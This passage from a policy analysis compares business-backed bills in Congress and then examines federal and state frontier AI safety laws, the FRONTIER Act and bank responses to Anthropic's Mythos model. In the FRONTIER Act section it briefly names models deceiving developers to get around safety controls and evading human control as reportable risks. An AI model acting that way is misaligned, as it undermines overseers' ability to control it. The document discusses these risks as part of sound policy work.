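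A few Democratic senators then kept the bill off the floor. Reason names Dianne Feinstein, Kirsten Gillibrand, Richard Blumenthal, Ed Markey and Tom Udall. Feinstein did not want untested vehicles on California's crowded freeways, and the bill would have displaced rules the state already had. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, which made cautious senators more reluctant.

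Five senators cannot sustain a filibuster, but by refusing unanimous consent they could force the majority leader to spend several days of floor time on the bill. The leadership had little time to spare. The sponsors could instead attach the bill to a larger year-end package, but the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* warned in late 2017 that this could threaten the bill's fragile bipartisan support.

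The opponents' most important ally was the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers and was worried about forced arbitration. A passenger who orders a driverless taxi accepts the company's terms on a phone, and those terms can require any claim to go to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The bills did not mention arbitration, as JD Supra notes, and the association wanted Congress to ban such terms.

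In December 2018 the sponsors offered new language that preserved claims under state law and made forced arbitration less likely. The trial lawyers accepted that section on a Monday, but later that week they read the rest of the draft, decided that other changes would harm consumers, and came out against the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support* reports that the sponsors had considered the lawyers' support critical to winning Democratic votes. Blumenthal thought the draft was progress but wanted more time to review it, according to the Los Angeles Times (2018). The bill died when Congress adjourned.

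The negotiators might have reached a deal with a few more weeks, although Feinstein objected to the cars themselves. Carmakers have since obtained some of what they wanted without a new statute. In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that a month later the administration was also working on safety requirements for how such cars behave on the road.

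### Research on many lobbying campaigns

Famous bills can be a misleading sample, because people remember the ones that came close to passing. A better sample comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki and colleagues. They drew lobbyists from federal disclosure reports, giving more weight to the more active ones, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, most of them obscure. They interviewed more than 300 people on all sides and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002.

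On about 60 percent of the issues, policy had not changed by the end. When it did change, it tended to change a lot. The advocates' money and other resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The side defending existing policy had a large advantage, as Krehbiel's model predicts. Money also often balanced out between the two sides, because rich organizations had poor allies and wealthy opponents.

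This makes it less likely that companies can simply buy a law. In the cases here, crypto companies spent more in the 2026 elections than in 2024 and then lost. Money may still matter, because existing policy may already reflect what wealthy groups won in earlier decades, as the researchers note, and groups with no money may never get an issue onto Congress's agenda.

Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) tested whether companies win in Congress when they are united. Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to identify more than 2,000 issues on which business was united between 1953 and 1996, and compared the outcomes in Congress with public opinion, election results and measures of corporate political activity. United business did not reliably win, but it did better when the public was friendlier to business and voters had elected more sympathetic members.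 Spending by corporate political committees made little difference.

Smith argues that a question must be broad to unite business, but broad questions, such as taxes and labor law, also attract voters and divide the parties. Companies have a better chance on narrow matters that the public ignores. The HIPAA data standards and the GENIUS Act fit this reasonably well, as does the failure of privacy law, which affects almost every company and voter. The Chamber's position doesn't always represent all of business, though. Its members opposed the Sarbanes-Oxley bill while the Business Roundtable supported it.

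### Six conditions

The table compares the five laws (the first five rows) and the four failed requests on conditions that might explain the results. "Yes" means the condition held when the law passed or the bill died. The column on opponents shows whether any opponent wanted to stop the bill and had the votes or the control of the schedule to do so.

| Law or bill | Inaction already costly to influential companies | Costs fell on others or were predictable | Agreed text | Must-pass bill or deadline | No organized opponent able to block | Public paying attention |
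|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime, 1984 and 1986 | Partly | Yes | Yes, by 1986 | 1984 only | Yes | Yes |
| HIPAA data standards, 1996 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, 2002 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes, after WorldCom | Yes |
| CAN-SPAM, 2003 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, after May 8 | No | Yes, after May 8 | No |
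| Privacy, 2022 and 2024 | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Breach notification, 2005–2015 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Partly |
| Self-driving cars, 2017–2018 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| CLARITY Act, 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |

Only the columns on agreed text and on opponents completely separate the bills that became law from those that failed. The column on opponents is somewhat suspect, because the clearest sign that an opponent could block a bill is that the bill failed. The reasons opponents gave way in the successful cases are more informative. Sponsors won some of them over with concessions, as Sarbanes did with Enzi and as Hagerty did with the nine Democrats who had stopped the stablecoin bill. In 2002 the WorldCom scandal made opposition too dangerous. The computer crime laws burdened no organized group, so sponsors had nobody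 to win over.

In the failed cases, opponents wanted concessions that business refused to make or could not make in time. Democrats' terms for a privacy law included a right to sue, which the Chamber rejected. California's privacy agency has ruled out broad preemption on any terms. On self-driving cars, the parties agreed on one section, but the session ended before they could fix the rest. Hagerty's negotiators faced a similar defeat in May 2025, but they still had 19 months left in that Congress.

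The harm companies faced if Congress did nothing also matters, though the pattern is less clear. It was high in four of the five successes. In the failures, companies could manage without a new law, for example by running one compliance program for 21 similar state laws or by relying on a friendly regulator. Companies in that position can hold out for better terms, and so can their opponents.

A deadline or a must-pass bill seems to help but isn't necessary. None of the four failures had one, but Sarbanes-Oxley and the GENIUS Act passed without one. A deadline helps only if missing it hurts the right people, and missing the 1999 deadline for a health privacy law did not.

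Public attention does not predict which of the laws that business asked for passed. It helped to pass the spam law and Sarbanes-Oxley, but the HIPAA standards and the GENIUS Act passed with little of it. After the crash in Tempe, public attention made it harder to pass a law that companies wanted. The allocation of costs does not predict the outcome any better, since self-driving companies asked for a bill with light duties and did not get it.

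### How much nine cases can show

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. Two columns fit the outcomes perfectly, but a single new case could change that for either one. Several entries are matters of judgment. Given the committee vote of 53 to 2, someone who did not know the outcomes might mark the 2022 privacy bill as having an agreed text. That column would then separate the groups less well. The cases are not fully independent, because the privacy, breach and self-driving bills went through the same House and Senate committees and involved some of the same people.

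The choice of cases probably makes business look more successful than it is. Five of the nine became law, while policy changed on only about 40 percent of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, and many of those changes were not what any given company wanted. The failures here are also unusual because each one reached at least a committee vote. Companies must have made many requests that no member of Congress turned into a bill, and these might have failed for other reasons, such as members' lack of interest.

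Comparing a law with earlier attempts to pass it avoids some of these problems, since the subject and many of the participants stay the same. All five laws had failed or stalled at least once before passing.

| Law | Earlier failure or delay | What changed before it passed | Had business changed its position first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer crime | Ribicoff's bills of 1977 and 1979 | Young hackers in the news, then a crime package on a spending bill | Little sign of it |
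| HIPAA data standards | Bills from 1992 to 1995 | Sponsors attached them to a popular insurance bill | No |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No floor date in June 2002 | WorldCom's disclosure | No, most opponents gave way afterwards |
| CAN-SPAM | The Burns-Wyden bill in 2002 | California's consent law | Yes, in October 2002 |
| GENIUS Act | The House bill of 2023 | The 2024 elections | No, but the industry spent far more on elections |

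The spam law is the only case in which business clearly changed sides before the law passed. In the other cases, companies either held the same position throughout or changed it after events had already moved Congress. Business support therefore explains little about when these laws passed. This is consistent with Kennard's finding that companies tended to support climate regulation once lawmakers already wanted it.

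Business support could have been necessary even if it was present in every case compared. To test this, we need a case where a company withdrew its support. For example, the Banking Committee postponed its vote on the CLARITY Act when Coinbase turned against the draft. One postponement is weak evidence, and banks were also fighting over the draft, but it suggests that an industry can block a law written for its benefit much more easily than it can get one passed.

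## AI developers and the contest over state AI laws

AI developers have asked Congress for roughly what email marketers got in 2003, a single federal law to replace differing state laws. Congress refused twice in 2025 and had still not passed such a law by December 2026. The developers are less united than the marketers were. Some have endorsed state safety laws that others fought, and they disagree about what to offer in return for a federal law.

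### The state laws

The first major bill was California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. It would also have required yearly outside audits starting in 2026 and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident.

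OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill could push engineers out of California and that frontier AI was a matter for federal law. Anthropic asked for changes and got several, including one that barred the attorney general from suing over negligent safety practices before they caused harm. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," but he did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous.

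Wiener's second bill, SB 53, left out the ban on risky releases and the shutdown requirement. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish whistleblowers. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final votes. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, saying it would prefer a federal standard but that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington." OpenAI did not endorse it. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat companies that signed up to federal or European safety arrangements as already complying with California's rules. Two trade groups, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress,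 lobbied against the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's SB 53 and signed it in December. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours from January 1, 2027, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

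Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

These laws are similar enough that one compliance program can cover most of them. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline, just as a company can meet every state's data breach notification deadline by following the strictest one. The current laws therefore give developers only a modest reason to want a federal law. Developers have more to fear from what other states may add, since Illinois went further than California only ten months after SB 53.

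### Attempts to stop the states

The industry's first large attempt in Congress to block state AI laws offered no federal rule in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a budget reconciliation bill that would have barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times essay as too blunt an instrument.

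On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws from the reconciliation bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, because senators who had promoted it, including Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the ban's sponsors lost even under reconciliation, and the Center for American Progress notes that similar proposals would probably need 60 votes outside that process.

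House leaders next tried to attach the preemption measure to the must-pass annual defense bill. In December 2025 Majority Leader Steve Scalise gave up and said the defense bill was not the "best place" for it, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. Attaching a measure to a larger bill had worked for the HIPAA data standards, which had no powerful opponents, but state officials and child safety groups opposed preemption.

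President Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since an executive order cannot repeal them. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband program. The administration also put direct pressure on Utah, where a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state senate after the administration called it "unfixable" in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting state senator.

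In March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, praised the framework's urgency and warned that overly restrictive rules might invite lawsuits. Republicans agreed only in part. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* contrasts the framework with a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, under which training AI on copyrighted work would not count as fair use. The White House considers such training legal but would leave the question to the courts. Disputes like this can bring a broad AI bill opponents who have no interest in safety rules.

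CCIA's case rests largely on cost. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Wagener also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Of the three frontier laws, only SB 53 had been signed by then, so most of the state legislation CCIA describes has little to do with frontier safety.

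### The June draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a federal bill that includes safety duties. Illinois legislators had passed SB 315 a few weeks earlier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* places the draft in an unusually active period that also included a White House order on AI security.

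The draft ran to 269 pages and covered workforce training, cybersecurity and research as well as frontier models, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Developers would have had to disclose information about their models, hire outside auditors and refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. Every large developer would also have had to retain a federally licensed private verification organization. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that such organizations would adapt faster than a regulator. State attorneys general would have shared enforcement with federal officials, as they do under the Clean Air Act.

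In return, the draft would have preempted state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI publicly opposed it within hours.

Observers disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the existing state frontier laws in place. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, told the same outlet that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling." Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation* cites an advocacy group's poll in which 56 percent of Obernolte's constituents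 and 63 percent of Trahan's opposed weakening such laws. The poll question asked about efforts to "weaken" safety laws, wording that probably raised those numbers.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors revised the frontier safety provisions and introduced them separately on July 23 as H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party.

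The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. For a sense of scale, 10,000 chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would need about 116 days to reach that total. The threshold measures the computing that went into a model, which is easy to count before anyone knows what the model can do. Above it, a developer's duties grow with its size:

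| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year, register with the government, and summarize risks from internal use every three months |
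| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Also retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months |

The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control.

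A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one has happened. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident involve no actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls. Developers would therefore have to report near misses, which the computer crime laws never required of banks.

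The bill provides for two kinds of outside review. A yearly auditor checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with its own published framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. A licensed verification organization judges whether a very large developer's framework and precautions are adequate, and the precautions count as adequate when the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

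That standard is hard to apply because a verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of a pandemic. A model with very large benefits could pass despite considerable risk. The verifier also works for the company it judges. Auditors had the same conflict before Sarbanes-Oxley, and the bill adopts some of that law's remedies. It would bar auditors and developers from holding a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and the Government Accountability Office would report on their independence every year.

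Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. A company that barely qualified as very large would take in about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be more than a fifth of its daily revenue.

The bill also lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order lapses after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary makes a fresh finding. A developer can demand a quick hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million a day.

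Developers have a reason to like this section. In June 2026 the administration used export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. The Institute for Law and AI called the result a de facto licensing system. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary's orders would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, though officials could still restrict it on other grounds. A developer would know who could stop its model for that reason, for how long, and where to appeal. Stablecoin issuers wanted a law for a similar reason.

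### From a ceiling to a floor

The July bill offered developers limited preemption of state AI laws. Section 9 would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. Trahan's summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targeted. States would have kept their general laws, rules on how people use AI, and laws protecting children.

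Trahan's office published *What They’re Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from people at nine organizations, none of them an AI developer or CCIA. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction," though passing it still looked like "a pretty heavy lift." Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to technology, liked its focus on a handful of companies. Several supporters wanted changes. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill gives developers at least a year before they must publish a framework, so immediate preemption could have left a year with neither the state nor the federal rule in force.

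Narrowing the preemption clause won over one earlier opponent. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had fought the June draft because its preemption reached too far. In *ICYMI*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the group calls the July bill the best proposal so far. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, instead promoted a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws.

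The House had not voted on it by mid-September, when no AI bill had yet reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating a separate safety bill with Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune. Those talks began largely because an Anthropic researcher had resigned over fears of uncontrolled AI, according to a Semafor report cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

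Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterms (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). On November 19, sixteen days after the vote, Trahan released a new summary that changed section 9 to floor preemption, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The election probably explains the timing, since Democrats who expect to control the schedule have less reason to trade away state laws.

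Under a federal floor, developers would lose most of what they wanted from the trade, because they would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state laws. Illinois could keep its audits, and New York could bring back the release ban that Hochul negotiated away. Developers would still get the limits on emergency orders, which do not depend on preemption. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of whether CCIA would accept a floor.

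The current bill lapses on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks strong legislation has become much more likely. Hashim also predicted that a frontier bill would pass in the first months of 2027 and that Trump might sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that only a light bill can succeed because it must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Both forecasts depend on Trump, whose administration has opposed strict state laws but has also forced a company to withdraw a model. Democrats are also considering other AI bills, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia,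 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), and these will compete for the same floor time.

### What developers say and what they pay for

OpenAI's public position has changed the most. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable models. In 2024 the company opposed SB 1047. In March 2025 it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws if they voluntarily shared their models with the federal government. That May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership.

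OpenAI moved partway back in June 2026, when it published a blueprint for a federal framework that included severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. These are binding duties, which is more than marketers offered in 2002. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the main requirements depend on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not exist yet and will take years to develop. The FRONTIER Act, which gives the government 180 days to write its rules for verifiers, faces the same problem.

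Anthropic's actions have matched its words more closely. It supported SB 53, opposed the 2025 ban on state laws and has since asked for a federal transparency standard. It also has commercial reasons for its position. It published its own safety framework in 2023, so complying with a law that requires one costs it less than it costs a competitor without one. Google and Meta said little in favor of binding rules and opposed SB 1047. The Financial Times report names both among the companies whose lobbyists wanted the ten-year ban. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it, but that statement did not commit the company to anything.

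CCIA has been the most consistent in opposing state AI laws. It opposed Connecticut's broad AI bill, SB 5, in committee in March 2026. In May it warned of a "fragmented regulatory environment" and asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto the bill, but he signed it. Trade groups often take positions that their members would rather not defend in public, so CCIA's lobbying may be a better guide to what large technology companies want than their own statements.

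Election spending follows a similar pattern. *$150 Million AI Policy Battle Moves to Campaign Trail* describes two opposing groups that planned to spend at least $150 million on the 2026 midterms. One of them, Leading the Future, had up to $100 million and supported candidates who preferred federal rules to state ones. Its backers include the venture capital firm a16z, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Brockman gave as an individual, so the money is not formally OpenAI's, but that makes little difference to a candidate targeted by the group's advertising. The group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

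Two former members of Congress, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, set up the rival effort to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group on that side. The New York Times reported the same month that Meta, which wants to avoid state AI laws, planned to spend $65 million, mostly on state races.

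The spending had little visible effect. According to Newsroom America's summary, technology writer Casey Newton concludes that pro-AI super PACs got almost nothing for their money. Hashim cautions that AI decided few races outside local contests and ballot measures on data centers, so the results are not evidence that voters punished candidates for taking the industry's money either. But the new majority will include many members whom Leading the Future did not help and some whom it tried to defeat. The crypto industry lost Democratic votes on the CLARITY Act after giving heavily to Trump's super PAC, and AI companies could face the same resentment.

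### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX voluntarily accepted some safety duties in the fall of 2026. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. The accord concerns AI in general, because an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI (Arnold & Porter, November 2026, *What's In A Name?*). On December 3 the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

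Because of the order of those dates, for the first month the auditors will be able to judge each company's conduct only against whatever standards it has written for itself. The accord also carries no legal penalty.

Supporters of voluntary rules can argue that such rules make a later law easier to write and pass. Companies that already employ auditors and safety teams lose little if Congress requires them, and regulators can copy standards that have worked in practice. State frontier laws developed in much this way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks voluntarily in 2023 and 2024, and SB 53 then made it a legal duty to publish and follow one. A trial period would also help answer the Institute for Security and Technology's objection, because someone has to work out how to audit a frontier developer before a law can require audits.

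The contrary view is that voluntary rules take the place of a law. A senator who does not want to vote for regulation can point to the accord and say the companies are already doing the work. OpenAI's 2025 proposal explicitly offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws. Nicholas Garcia of Public Knowledge wrote that "the frontier needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails." A company can also drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, which is when the public most needs the company to keep it.

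The record so far partly supports each side. Seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. More than three years later, Congress had passed no frontier safety law, while the states had passed three. Voluntary practice seems to make a law easier to write but not to make Congress more eager to pass it. The six companies could settle part of the question by supporting a bill that makes the accord's duties binding. The FRONTIER Act already contains an audit duty they could endorse.

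### Do the rules protect large developers?

Many in the industry see safety rules as a way for established developers to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said hurt startups. His accusation applies Stigler's argument about control over entry to a company that asks for rules in the name of safety.

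The usual reply is that these laws exempt small companies. SB 53's framework duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's audits begin at $1 billion in AI spending over three years, far more than an ordinary startup spends. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who sponsored the bill, says it targets only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In Kennard's model, a company gains from a rule only if the rule costs its rival more than twice as much. A rule that a startup does not have to follow costs the startup nothing, so a larger company cannot use it to hurt the startup.

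This reply answers the charge about startups well but leaves three difficulties, the first of which concerns companies in the middle. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is about 1.5 percent of yearly AI spending for a developer that barely counts as large, and 0.15 percent for one that barely counts as very large. The very large company must also pay for a verifier, which narrows the gap. Still, the companies most likely to suffer are the serious challengers to the leaders, and a well-prepared leader might welcome that.

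The bill's lowest tier also has no minimum revenue. A startup that fine-tunes someone else's very large open model might count as a frontier developer, depending on how the government reads the clause that counts fine-tuning together with the original training. It would then have only two modest duties, to report on each new model and to give prompt notice of serious incidents, but both would apply in full.

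The exemption can also leave dangerous models uncovered, as Newsom objected in 2024. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may eventually do what only a much larger one can do today. The FRONTIER Act requires the government to review the thresholds at least every two years and take such advances into account, but allows it only to raise them. If small models became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

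## Banks, insurers and other companies that use AI

AI developers would bear most of the cost of a frontier safety law, so the law's most likely business supporters are companies that use AI or could be harmed by its misuse. In 2026 many of these companies organized to influence AI policy, and some of their executives described the dangers in strong terms. But the companies mostly asked for information, continuity and help with cyber defense, and very few of their requests would bind developers.

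### The April meeting at the Treasury

On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury to warn them about Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists the heads of Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley among those summoned. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend.

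During testing, Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of companies, including Apple, Amazon and JPMorgan, so they could find and fix flaws first. None of Anthropic's examples involved a bank's own systems, but in one, its security team got past a browser's protections in a way that could have let a hacker's website read data from a victim's bank.

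Regulators arranged the meeting on short notice, without the banks asking for it, and told them to protect their own systems. *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, published in Notice & Comment, reports that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement, and argues that this informality left the banks legally exposed. If hackers later broke into one of the five banks through a flaw of the kind that Mythos finds, shareholders could sue the directors for ignoring a warning about a central risk, and investors could claim that the bank should have disclosed the risk under a 2023 SEC cybersecurity rule. In either case, nobody could show exactly what Bessent and Powell had said. The article adds that the FTC could penalize unreasonable security practices, but this point is less convincing because the FTC generally has no authority over banks.

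As a remedy, the article proposes joint guidance from the banking agencies. Officials would have to write a summary of any such meeting, and each bank would have to give the summary to its board's risk committee. The proposal would place no duties on Anthropic.

Banks could again be harmed by other people's use of computers, as they could when Congress wrote the computer crime laws in the 1980s. Back then, banks had some of the evidence of danger and kept quiet about it, but this time the government brought the evidence to them.

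### Dimon's alliance

JPMorgan had already launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure in February 2026 with Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy. At the time, some operators of essential services were losing faith in the federal government's willingness and ability to help them, according to *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026).

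In July Dimon began calling other chief executives to recruit them. Almazora (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Jamie Dimon leads new industry push to manage AI risks across banking* that more than 40 companies had joined by early August. Cyberattacks on water systems in Minnesota and other states had made the effort more urgent. Dimon said that month that "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos," and argued that access to such models should come with guardrails.

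The group's own announcement is much milder than Dimon's remark. On September 29, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) said it had nearly fifty members in communications, energy, finance, information technology, transportation and water, with Dimon as chair. It listed seven aims. Five are practical:

- fix the vulnerabilities that AI exposes
- plan defenses against physical and cyber attacks
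- make open-source code safer
- help organizations adopt language models securely
- build systems for recovering from an attack

The other two are to stay in close contact with the administration and Congress, and to advance "sound public policy" on infrastructure security. None of the seven mentions a specific law or a duty on AI developers.

The membership may explain why. Sixteen of the listed chief executives run financial companies, including all five bankers whom Bessent and Powell summoned in April. But the heads of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are also listed, and Google and Nvidia signed the White House accord on the day of the announcement. An alliance that includes sellers of AI can easily agree on patching software, but would find it much harder to agree on what a developer must prove before releasing a model.

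JPMorganChase's advice to other companies also concentrates on defense. *200 days into the frontier* (2026) warns that attackers are finding vulnerabilities much faster than companies can fix them, and it tells chief executives to replace outdated technology, make decisions faster and build resilience. This is sensible advice that companies can follow without waiting for Congress. A frontier safety law would instead try to limit what the attackers' new tools can do.

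### America's AI Deployer Council

Seven large companies that use AI launched their own lobbying group on November 19, 2026: FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines. In an open letter, they complained that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*). JPMorgan and FedEx also belong to Dimon's alliance.

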